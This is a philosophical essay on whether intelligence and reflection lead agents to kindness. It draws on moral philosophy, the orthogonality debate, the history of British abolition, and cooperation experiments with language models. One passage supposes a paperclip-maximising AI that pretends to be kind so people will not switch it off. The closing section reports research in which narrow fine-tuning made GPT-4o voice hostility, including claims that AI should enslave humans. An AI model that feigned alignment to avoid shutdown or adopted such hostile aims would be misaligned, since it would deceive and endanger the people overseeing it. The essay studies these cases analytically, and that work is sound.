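Reason and reflection lead an agent to kindness only if the agent discovers the moral truth, cares about it, and acts on it even when that requires sacrifice. A failure at any step leaves cruelty possible. Many American slaveholders never discovered the truth because they sincerely believed that God approved of slavery. Some psychopaths can explain why an act is wrong but don't care. Patrick Henry, the Virginian politician, wrote in a 1773 letter that he could not justify owning slaves and kept them because living without them was inconvenient. He knew the truth and seems to have been ashamed, but he didn't act on it.

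Suppose a powerful agent has a 90% chance of discovering the truth, an 80% chance of caring about it if it does, and an 80% chance of acting on it if it cares. It then has a 58% chance of doing all three. If five such agents share power and their chances are independent, there is only a 6% chance that all five will. Assuming independence is too pessimistic, because an argument that convinces one good reasoner will probably convince others, but even a small chance of failure at each step adds up.

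For reason to lead every agent to kindness, the moral truth must also support kindness. Thomas Aquinas, one of the most careful reasoners of the Middle Ages, argued that the saved in heaven would see the sufferings of the damned and rejoice in God's justice. If it were true that some people deserve endless pain, better reasoning would lead agents to approve of more suffering.

### Arguments that reason requires concern for others

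Some philosophers in Kant's tradition think that a selfish person contradicts himself. Alan Gewirth argued in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that anyone who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as worth pursuing. Since he can't pursue anything without some freedom and well-being, he must claim a right to both. His only ground for this claim is that he has purposes. Everyone else with purposes has the same ground, so he must grant them the same right.

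Christine Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from our ability to step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To answer, we need some idea of who we are, such as a parent or a citizen. We could give up most of these roles, but not our need for reasons to act, which comes from being human. So anyone who values anything must value his own humanity. Korsgaard then argues that reasons are public, like the meanings of words, so he must value the humanity of others too.

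Both arguments are weakest where they move from oneself to other people. The overseer of the cotton pickers values his own freedom and can admit that the pickers have just as good a reason to value theirs, but it doesn't follow that he has a reason to free them. Similarly, a goalkeeper can agree that the striker has good reason to score without having any reason to let him. Gewirth would answer that the overseer claims a right to freedom, which he can't consistently deny to others. But the overseer can want his freedom, and fight for it, without claiming that anyone owes it to him.

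Even if one of these arguments is sound, a person can see that his attitudes are inconsistent and go on living with them, as Henry did. The arguments also begin with beings that reflect on their reasons, so they don't directly cover hens. Korsgaard later argued, in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), that we have duties to animals, but her argument needs further premises that a reasoner could reject.

Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that you have reason to do what a fully rational version of you would want you to do. That version has no false beliefs, knows everything relevant, and has a coherent set of desires. Smith thought that all fully rational agents would want the same things done in the same circumstances, which would mean that a sadist's rational self would want him to stop.

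Part of Michael Smith's evidence was that moral debate has tended to produce agreement, which he thought moral facts best explained. Hassan (2019) challenges this argument in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, arguing that people can also come to agree for reasons that have little to do with good arguments. In 1890, for example, after intense pressure from the United States government, the president of the Mormon church announced a revelation that ended polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

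Current moral disagreement also doesn't settle whether reason and reflection lead every agent to kindness. Hassan calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who were rational, open to new evidence and fully informed of the relevant non-moral facts, and no real debate has met those conditions.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit hoped that the main moral theories would agree. He argued that the best versions of three rival theories lead to the same principles, and compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. He also believed that we have a reason to prevent agony, whatever we want.

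Parfit was a moral realist, which means he thought some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels. An optimist can argue that if moral truths are as independent of us as mathematical ones, more intelligent agents should find more of them, wherever they start. People in Babylon, India and China, for example, all knew Pythagoras's theorem. Moral disagreement might persist today because philosophy is too hard for human brains. In a passage that Forethought quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs.

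This is a reasonable argument about discovery, and someone confident in moral realism should expect future agents to know more about morality than we do. But unlike someone who learns a theorem about triangles, a slaveholder who learns that slavery is wrong has a great deal to lose by acting on it.

### Hume, Williams and an ideally coherent Caligula

David Hume thought that reason alone could never motivate kindness. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that we use reason to learn what is true and how to get what we want, but our passions determine what we want. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. He also thought that nearly everyone feels some natural sympathy. If he was right, kindness depends on that sympathy, and an agent without it could reason perfectly and remain indifferent to others.

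Bernard Williams (1979) argued in *Internal and External Reasons* that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from what already motivates him. In a later essay, he imagined a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care when others tell him to be nicer. Williams was willing to call the man selfish and brutal, but not to say that he has a reason to change if nothing he cares about would lead him to it. Williams counted imagination as part of deliberation, so a man who vividly pictured his wife's life might find that he cared after all. Reflection could therefore still improve most people, since they usually have some kindness already.

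In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, Sharon Street (2009) considers somebody with no kindness at all. Her example, taken from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to maximise the suffering of others. He knows all the facts, including how pain feels, his desires don't conflict, and he never makes a mistake about how to satisfy them. Street concludes that he makes no error. No argument would show him, from his own point of view, that he should stop, though we have every reason to stop him.

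A realist will reply that wanting the wrong thing is itself an error. Parfit invented a case to support this reply, and Street's title refers to it. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except for pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on a Wednesday. His preferences are consistent, yet he seems irrational, because pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday. The essay *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses the case to question the assumption that intelligence puts no limit on an agent's goals.

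Street defends the man who is indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays by imagining him in more detail. Perhaps he becomes detached on Tuesdays, like a monk who stays calm while hot coals burn him, so that the pain doesn't make him suffer. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that this changes the example, and proposes a test. The man must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, which he will fully experience. If necessary, a machine will prevent his detachment by making him think Tuesday is Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he picks Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

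That is a good reply about what counts as irrational, but it doesn't help much in predicting behaviour. A man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays will still book his operation for a Tuesday, even if philosophers call him irrational. Similarly, Caligula could be making a serious error and never have a motive to correct it.

The Caligula example shows that an intelligent agent could be cruel for the sake of cruelty, not that such agents are likely. The same reasoning applies to an agent that is merely indifferent, which matters more for the discount. If Caligula makes no error, neither does the paperclip maker, and an indifferent agent can still be cruel or make threats when that serves its goals.

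Street has also questioned whether we could discover an independent moral truth. *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a blog post in a series on another of her papers, describes her challenge to realists to reconcile mind-independent values with the messy history of our moral faculties. Evolution favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and raise children, whether or not those beliefs were true. If moral truth is independent of us, it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had led us to it. A realist can answer that some moral claims are more likely to be true than others, and that pain is more likely to be bad than counting blades of grass is to be important. But this answer relies on the moral judgements that evolution gave us, and an agent with a different history might judge differently.

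### The orthogonality thesis and its critics

Bostrom (2012) applied this separation of intelligence from goals to artificial minds in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, unlike money, which it wants for what money can buy. By "intelligence", Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He pointed out that the thesis could therefore be true even if a fully rational agent would have to be moral, because an AI system could plan very well while lacking whatever faculty responds to moral reasons.

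In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When they predict that machines will surpass us at everything, they mean general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to question our own goals. But they mean only skill at achieving a goal when they predict that such a machine might pursue a pointless or terrible one. Müller and Cannon argued that a machine that surpassed us in general intelligence would surely be able to ask whether making paperclips was worthwhile.

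Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, replies that the thesis doesn't require a superintelligence to lack moral knowledge or the ability to reconsider its goals. The system could understand morality perfectly and still have no reason, given its current goal, to replace it with a better one. In Dung's example, someone who wants his football team to win has good reason not to start supporting the other side, because his own team would then be less likely to win.

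Suppose a system that cares only about paperclips considers becoming kind. It predicts that it will make ten million paperclips if it stays as it is and one million if it becomes kind. It judges both futures by the number of paperclips, so it stays as it is. It would have a reason to become kind if people would otherwise switch it off, but pretending to be kind might work just as well. Dung says only that a system would lack a reason to change in most situations. Surrogate goals that could protect an agent from threats are another exception, since adding one can help the agent achieve its existing goals.

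The reply works well for an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal, but humans don't judge that way. A person can come to care about strangers after an illness or a friendship without first calculating whether caring will serve his existing goals. Müller and Cannon may therefore be right about machines that develop and revise their goals as loosely as people do. Dung offers tentative reasons to expect the thesis to hold for systems built with methods like today's, especially reinforcement learning. But he mostly defends the thesis against objections rather than estimating how often intelligent systems would have bad goals.

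Dung also describes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, which might suggest a link between intelligence and moral insight. This evidence is weak. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, and the regime had taken away their jobs. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, campaigned for the Nazis. In January 1942, fifteen officials met at Wannsee, near Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, and about half held doctorates.

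### Why Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt convergence

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a much more ambitious form of convergence, in which most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would work out what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational" convergence. If it were likely, even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a wonderful future, because he would discover what is good and come to want it. A surprising number of people who read early drafts of the essay believed this.

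Moorhouse and MacAskill think this kind of convergence is unlikely whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, agents are more likely to reach the same correct moral beliefs, but those beliefs may be very far from what people want now and could even seem alien. Internalists think that anyone who believes an act is wrong must feel some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people who don't want to change may avoid learning the truth, as people sometimes avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity. Externalists think that a person can believe an act is wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. If so, everyone could know the truth and ignore it.

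If realism is false, no independent truth leads people to agree. Two people could both decide to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible and still disagree about which experiences count as most pleasant and which kinds of brain produce them best. Forethought compares the chance of agreeing on all such details to that of two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. People would also have to agree on how to reflect, such as how much to trust their first intuitions when these conflict with a simple theory.

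Superintelligent advisers wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because people choose what to ask for. Politicians tend to appoint advisers who share their outlook and can help them act on it, and they rarely ask to be told that their values are wrong. Most people would also refuse some of the advice. If a man learned that countless years of reflection would lead him to stop giving his partner's interests any special importance, he would probably still buy her a birthday present.

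Great wealth might make up for weak motivation. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is

$$U(x, y) = 100 \ln x + y,$$

where $x$ is what she spends on herself and $y$ what she spends on others, both in thousands of dollars. The next thousand dollars gives her $100/x$ units of satisfaction if she spends it on herself and 1 unit if she spends it on others. She therefore keeps the first \$100,000 and gives away the rest. With \$50,000 she gives nothing, but with a billion she gives away 99.99%. If future people are millions of times richer than we are, even slight concern for others could direct most of their resources.

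Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some force, but selfish wants don't always run out. Somebody might want an ever longer life of bliss, or more galaxies than his rival has. They estimate that billionaires give away about \$50 billion a year, or around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return. According to a footnote in the Forethought essay, though, this is a much larger share of their actual spending, perhaps 20 to 50%. Cruelty depends less on how much people give than on whether they will accept a small loss to spare somebody pain, which a very rich person can afford more easily than a poor one.

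### The random walk and what could stop it

People today agree on a lot, including the value of health and wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this may be because we have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who start in the same place and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will take them far apart. A footnote in the Forethought essay models reflection as a random walk in two dimensions. If each person takes $n$ steps of one metre, and every step is in a random direction, the typical distances (the root mean square) are

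$$\text{from the start: } \sqrt{n}, \qquad \text{from each other: } \sqrt{2n}.$$

Two people are typically about 14 metres apart after 100 steps and about 141 metres apart after 10,000 steps, so a hundred times as much reflection produces ten times as much disagreement.

The model assumes that good arguments don't pull people in any particular direction, but a believer in convergence would say they do. Suppose that before each random step, each person moves a tenth of the way back towards the same fixed point. However long they walk, they will typically be about 3.2 metres apart. Even a weak pull prevents unlimited disagreement, so the random walk illustrates what happens without a pull but gives no evidence that there isn't one.

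Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that something could pull agents towards the correct moral view, either better arguments for it or something in the nature of good experiences that makes whoever has them believe they are good. They think the most plausible possibilities are that hardly anyone converges, or that humans, aliens and AI systems broadly converge on the same view. They doubt the common belief that humans will agree with one another but not with other kinds of mind, because shared human preferences are too imprecise to lead everyone to the same narrow target. That doubt depends on the target being narrow, and shared preferences could still be precise enough to rule out torture.

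### Choosing how to reflect

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the idea that you should value what an ideal version of you would value. That version might know every fact, imagine every life vividly and have consistent desires. The idea seems to explain how a person can be wrong about values even if there is no independent moral truth. But somebody has to decide which changes make a person ideal and which merely turn him into someone else.

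Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on her. She will think it opened her eyes if she reads it, and that it would have brainwashed her if she doesn't. Without an independent truth, there may be no fact about which judgement is correct.

Carlsmith also imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light, for reasons the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand, and says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith concludes that his imagined selves can advise him but can't make the decision for him.

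The same problem arises with cruel desires. A woman who enjoys seeing a colleague suffer but wishes she didn't will probably lose the desire through reflection, because she already wants to be rid of it. But a fanatic who is proud of his hatred might choose a way of reflecting that takes the hatred for granted. Reflecting that way could make him better informed and more consistent, and lead him to hate more people as a result.

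In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticise the assumption behind much of this debate, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. It holds that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and no bias or coercion, will end up with the same correct beliefs and values. They think much work on AI safety relies on it implicitly. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry.

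Leibo and colleagues think some disagreements persist even when people get more education, information and time to think. Communities also differ in what they count as evidence. One may trust experiments and another sacred texts or the judgement of elders, so they may not agree on what would settle an argument. The researchers think societies hold together through courts, customs and compromise, and that trying to impose a single vision of the good could become coercive.

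The evidence from Leibo and colleagues comes from people who are far from ideal reasoners, so it can't rule out convergence under ideal conditions. Their comparison with geometry also has limits, because somebody designing institutions can choose not to rely on convergence, but somebody predicting how future agents will behave needs to know whether it will happen. Leibo and colleagues say it is better to study convergence than to assume it. Until there is better evidence, assuming convergence can't justify a large discount on historical cruelty.

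### Whether agents could agree about torture alone

Agents who disagree about the best possible world might still agree that torture is bad. This requires much less agreement than Moorhouse and MacAskill are looking for. The needle-in-a-haystack example doesn't count against this, because people can recognise agony as bad without finding the best experience.

Pain may also push agents towards agreement, since any being that feels it normally has a drive to escape it, and so has direct experience of something that seems bad. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether this could lead people to agree even if realism is false. They judge that it isn't enough, because people value some unpleasant experiences, such as hard exercise and sad films. That is a good reason to doubt that people would agree on the best life, but a weak reason to doubt that they would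 agree torture is bad. A runner can stop and usually has a reason to go on, and few people value agony they are helpless to stop in the same way.

Even this agreement might not last without something that pulls people back to it. Suppose people who hate torture start at 10 on a scale where anyone below 0 likes it. If each step of reflection moves them one point up or down at random, about 14% will be below 0 after 100 steps and about 46% after 10,000. But if each person moves a tenth of the way back towards 10 before every step, nobody will ever reach 0. Beings that have felt pain might feel such a pull, but an AI system that has never felt pain might not, and would then have to get its concern from its training or from an argument.

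Agreement that pain is bad leads to kindness only if it includes a desire that others not suffer, and that desire is strong enough to affect what people do. Caligula agrees that pain is bad for the person who feels it, and so does anyone who threatens torture, because the threat depends on it. By 2014, 155 countries had ratified the United Nations treaty against torture, yet Amnesty International had received reports of torture from 141 countries over the previous five years. Leibo and colleagues describe condemnations of war crimes as widely held but historically contingent, and imperfect in practice.

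The agreement also has to cover every being that can suffer. People can sincerely condemn torture and still exclude hens or digital minds, because they doubt these beings feel pain or because they have never thought about them. Better knowledge should reduce that doubt, at least among people who don't profit from it.

The weaker claim therefore supports a substantial discount for cruelty for its own sake, at least when the future agents are humans who reflect freely. Most people start with some sympathy, and a little sympathy is enough to outweigh the enjoyment of somebody else's pain. The discount for profitable cruelty and for threats should be much smaller, because mild concern for others does much less to prevent either.

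## Where kindness has come from: abolition, intelligence and trained AI systems

Mild sympathy rarely outweighs a large profit, so it matters a lot whether people have ever made real sacrifices to end profitable cruelty, and why. Britain's campaign against slavery is the best-known example. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and passed its emancipation act in 1833, and the navy spent decades hunting other countries' slave ships. If good reasoning produced this campaign, any sufficiently intelligent agent might behave the same way. But if the campaign depended on particular beliefs and political luck, agents with a different history might not.

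### Whether the slave trade was already failing

The historian Eric Williams doubted that kindness had much to do with abolition. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that profits from slavery had helped to pay for Britain's industrialisation, and that British industry then outgrew the sugar colonies. Planters were producing more sugar than they could sell, and manufacturers who wanted free trade resented the protected market that kept West Indian sugar expensive. Williams gave the abolitionists some credit, but thought they won because their cause had come to suit powerful economic interests. If he was right, abolition is weak evidence of benevolence, because it shows people dropping a cruel practice once it stopped being profitable.

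Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament ended it. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, uses some of his figures. British ships carried 52% of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, with both shares rising.

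Kaufmann and Pape call Williams's thesis discredited, which may be too strong. The historian David Beck Ryden has since argued that overproduction was cutting planters' profits in the years just before 1807. High output is consistent with his argument, since producing too much sugar creates a glut. But a few bad years for planters can't explain why Britain spent the next sixty years trying to stop Brazilians and Cubans from importing slaves, an effort that tended to raise sugar prices for British consumers.

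### What the campaign cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost the country 1.78% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease. By comparison, rich countries spent an average of 0.23% of national income on development aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996.

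Taxpayers covered only a small part of that cost. The naval, legal and diplomatic work came to 0.05% of national income, and compensation for emancipation came to 0.09%, all of it paid to slaveholders. Most of the rest is business that Britain would have done if it had kept importing slaves, including 0.55% for the slave trade itself and 0.54% for exports to the West Indies. These estimates depend on assumptions about how trade would have developed without abolition. (The separate items in the estimate also add up to 1.95%. They match the total only if one leaves out lost exports to West Africa.)

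Still, many supporters knew abolition would cost them money. In 1789, a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose sales in Africa. Between 1835 and 1846, import duties that protected sugar grown by free workers cost British consumers at least £5 million a year. Parliament then began to equalise the duties, which made it easier to sell slave-grown sugar in Britain, so the public's willingness to pay had a limit.

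Parliament voted on a motion to withdraw the African squadron in 1850, but the naval patrols survived. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on the votes about ending the patrols, which found that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason for supporting the patrols. This is good evidence that moral conviction can outweigh a national economic interest, but weaker evidence about slaveholders, most of whom fought abolition until Parliament paid them.

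### How a common opinion became a movement

By the middle of the eighteenth century, most Britons already thought slavery was immoral because it violated a universal right to liberty. Yet Kaufmann and Pape point out that no significant group demanded action against it before the 1780s. If reasoning led people to the correct belief, something else had to make them act on it.

Kaufmann and Pape think the main motive for abolition was religious. The movement's core supporters were Methodists, Baptists, Quakers and other Protestants outside the established Church. They cared about the slaves, but they also saw slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the Church hierarchy, and believed God would punish England if it didn't reform.

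These Protestants were a small minority, with the three largest groups making up about 3.5% of English adults in 1807 and about 6% in the mid-1830s. They succeeded partly because the main parties were often closely matched. In 1807 the ruling elite hoped that abolishing the trade would repair its reputation. In 1832 religious dissenters helped the Whigs win power and could demand emancipation in return. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that Britain would almost certainly not have paid such high costs without this political luck.

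Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) examines how the British abolition movement began. Quakers already had a network on both sides of the Atlantic and had been pressing their own members to free their slaves. They petitioned Parliament in 1783, and nine of the twelve founders of the London abolition committee in 1787 were Quakers. Evangelicals within the Church of England, such as William Wilberforce, brought connections in Parliament and hoped the cause would help them reform British morals more generally.

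The American war gave both groups their opportunity. During the dispute, British writers mocked colonists who demanded liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists answered that British merchants had sold them the slaves. After losing the war, Britain could recover some moral standing by opposing the slave trade. Brown's title calls this "moral capital". Brown thought the movement could easily never have happened. The war also removed the planters of Virginia and South Carolina from the empire. Had they remained in it, they would probably have helped West Indian planters defend slavery.

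### Whether abolition would have happened anyway

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill draws on Brown's work to argue that abolition was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone differently. The Netherlands supports his case. It was rich, commercial and highly literate, but it never had a mass antislavery movement and kept slavery in its Caribbean colonies until 1863. Industrial economies can also use forced labour. In August 1944, foreign workers and prisoners of war made up about a quarter of Germany's workforce, and most of them were forced to work.

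Somebody would arguably have abolished slavery even without the British campaign. Vermont's constitution restricted it in 1777, and Pennsylvania began gradual emancipation in 1780. Enslaved people in the French colony that became Haiti revolted in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, though Napoleon restored it in 1802. But these events were not fully independent. Quakers campaigned in Pennsylvania as well as London. Denmark decided in 1792 to end its slave trade partly because its ministers expected Britain and France to end theirs soon and then pressure smaller countries.

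The timing of an event can be a matter of luck even if the event is likely to happen eventually. Suppose that each year there was a 2% chance of a successful abolition movement forming somewhere. The chance of at least one within a century would be

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

However, this assumes that the yearly chance stays the same. Slaveholders who become richer can buy more political influence, and a government with better surveillance might stop a movement before it starts. People also suffer during the delay. Even with British patrols, slavers shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade between 1811 and 1850.

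Some country would probably have banned the slave trade within a century or so of 1807. It is much less clear that another country would have had the will and the navy to impose its ban on others. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade.

### Moral progress as evidence of moral truth

*A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer 2016) argues that explanations of abolition in individual countries miss a larger pattern. Slavery is now illegal everywhere. The murder rate in Europe has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Torture and wars of conquest have become much less respectable, and women have gained the vote in most countries. Huemer thinks these changes belong together because they all express equal respect for persons. They have continued for centuries and affected nearly every society.

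Genes can't have changed quickly enough to explain the spread of liberal values. Huemer also doubts that slavery ended because it didn't suit industrial economies, since it would then be a strange coincidence that attitudes to war, torture and women's rights moved in the same liberal direction. He concludes that liberal values spread because they are objectively correct and people are gradually discovering this.

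The discovery can be gradual, with no one working out the whole truth alone. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice some of their society's errors. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Huemer thinks such reformers tend to argue better than their opponents and, because they are often writers, professors or political leaders, to have more influence. They move society a little closer to the truth, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. If this is correct, we should expect future agents who reason well to continue the process, and we should give past cruelty somewhat less weight in predicting how they will behave.

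Huemer is right that so many changes in one direction are unlikely to be due to chance. If views on ten moral questions were each equally likely to become more or less liberal, independently of the others, the chance of all ten becoming more liberal would be 1 in 1,024. But if a single cause moved all ten together, the chance would be 1 in 2, and that cause might have nothing to do with moral truth.

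In the Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several causes of this kind. Liberal values may have spread in one great wave that depended on who industrialised first and who won the Second World War. Liberal societies may also do better economically in an industrial age, an advantage that could disappear if AI systems make human labour worthless. Or countries may have adopted similar values because conformity makes trade easier and war less likely.

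Conformity can make the evidence from abolition look stronger than it is. Huemer charts abolition in 49 countries, but Britain pressed many countries to give up slavery or the slave trade, which means far fewer than 49 came to abolition independently. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that we judge progress by values that this history gave us. If history had gone differently, people might well have looked back and seen progress towards their own values instead.

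None of this shows that Huemer is wrong about moral truth, though Hopster (2019) argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the historical evidence fits better if there is no independent moral truth. The practical problem for the discount is that several explanations fit the past about equally well, and only some of them predict that progress will continue among very different agents.

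Even a reliable cause of progress might not help every victim. Enslaved people, colonised peoples and women could protest, strike and persuade others. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that chickens can't do this, and that somebody could design digital minds that never complain. People treat farmed animals much worse than they did in 1900, even though concern for animals has probably grown and Huemer writes that it is hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal.

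### Intelligence and cooperation in people

Huemer's account relies on a link between reasoning well and having better values. Experiments on cooperation test a small part of this link, often using the prisoner's dilemma. In a common version of this game, two players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. A selfish player in a single round should therefore defect (refuse to cooperate), whatever the other player does.

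Repeating the game changes this. Suppose there is always a chance $\delta$ of another round, and your partner will cooperate until you defect and never again afterwards. Cooperation pays if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which is true when $\delta$ is at least 1/2. At a 75% chance of another round, cooperation is worth 12 points on average and defection 8. At 25%, cooperation is worth 4 and defection about 5.3.

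*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested whether intelligence helps people cooperate in such games. The researchers used a test of abstract reasoning to sort participants into higher- and lower-scoring groups. When the game was likely to continue, both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first, but the higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate much more often. The advantage was large when players had to give up an immediate gain to avoid a later loss. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes kindness, had only a temporary effect.

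This supports the idea that intelligent agents will miss fewer opportunities to help each other. But the higher-scoring participants cooperated because they gained from it, and they cooperated much less when the game was likely to end soon. As with trade, this kind of cooperation doesn't protect slaves, because they can't refuse to continue.

### Reasoning and cooperation in AI systems

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can change how much a model reasons before it answers. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a four-player game. Each player either keeps an endowment or puts it into a shared pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally. The group earns the most if all four contribute, but each contributor gets back only half of her own contribution, so each player earns more by keeping the money.

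Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how often each contributed in 100 single-round trials.

| Models | Ordinary | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 |

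Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every row, but the size of the drop varied widely. The Claude comparison is probably the most informative about reasoning because it tests the same model with extended thinking off and on. GPT-4o and o1 are different models, so differences in training may explain much of the gap between them.

Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o split its decision into steps. With 15 steps, it contributed only 33% of the time. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step included ensuring its own self-interest, so the selfishness there was written into the steps rather than discovered through reasoning.

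Selfish play didn't always earn the reasoning models more points. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points each, while groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by exploiting GPT-4o's contributions, but every player earned less as the share of o1 models grew. Unlike the higher-scoring people in the experiments by Proto and his colleagues, o1 didn't learn to cooperate for its own long-term benefit.

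Newer models vary widely in how much they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models were similar in how well they coordinated and how many steps ahead they reasoned about other players, but their cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which developer made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model.

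Affonso also found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across small OpenAI models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's. The OpenAI trend depends partly on which models one compares, since the larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Within some model families, more capable models were more cooperative.

High cooperation rates can also come from different motives. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine of a ten-round game, but never in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have applied the usual argument for defecting in the last round.

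Other experiments from 2026 found mostly conditional cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that cooperation by three recent reasoning models averaged 91.2 with generous partners and 17.7 with extortionate ones. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defected in single-round games, with or without reasoning. Contracts and mediators were the best ways to get capable models to cooperate. Repeating the game worked much less well when a model's partners kept changing. These results fit the view that capable agents will cooperate when institutions make it worthwhile.

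Bad results don't always come from bad values. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a task in which the models lost nothing by sharing information. OpenAI's o3 still withheld information to bargain with. GPT-4.1-mini almost never deliberately withheld information, but performed poorly because it wasn't competent enough.

All these games measure selfishness, such as whether a model keeps its points, more than cruelty. None required a model to reflect for a long time on what is worth wanting. For both reasons, the results can't refute Huemer or anyone else who believes that ideal reasoners would become kind. They do show that today's models can be good at strategic reasoning without being generous.

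### How narrow training can change a model's values

The clearest evidence that an AI system's values depend on its training comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026; first reported in 2025). The researchers gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI systems should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

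Training on secure code didn't produce similar behaviour, and neither did training a model to comply with harmful requests. Training on the same insecure code didn't produce it either when the user had asked for the code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learned from the apparent intention behind the code, becoming hostile when the examples looked like sabotage but not when they looked like honest help.

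Training on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, had a similar effect to training on insecure code, especially when the test questions resembled the training examples. Other researchers produced the effect by training models on bad medical or financial advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the kind of misbehaviour can depend on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommended harmful actions. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training affects behaviour so widely.

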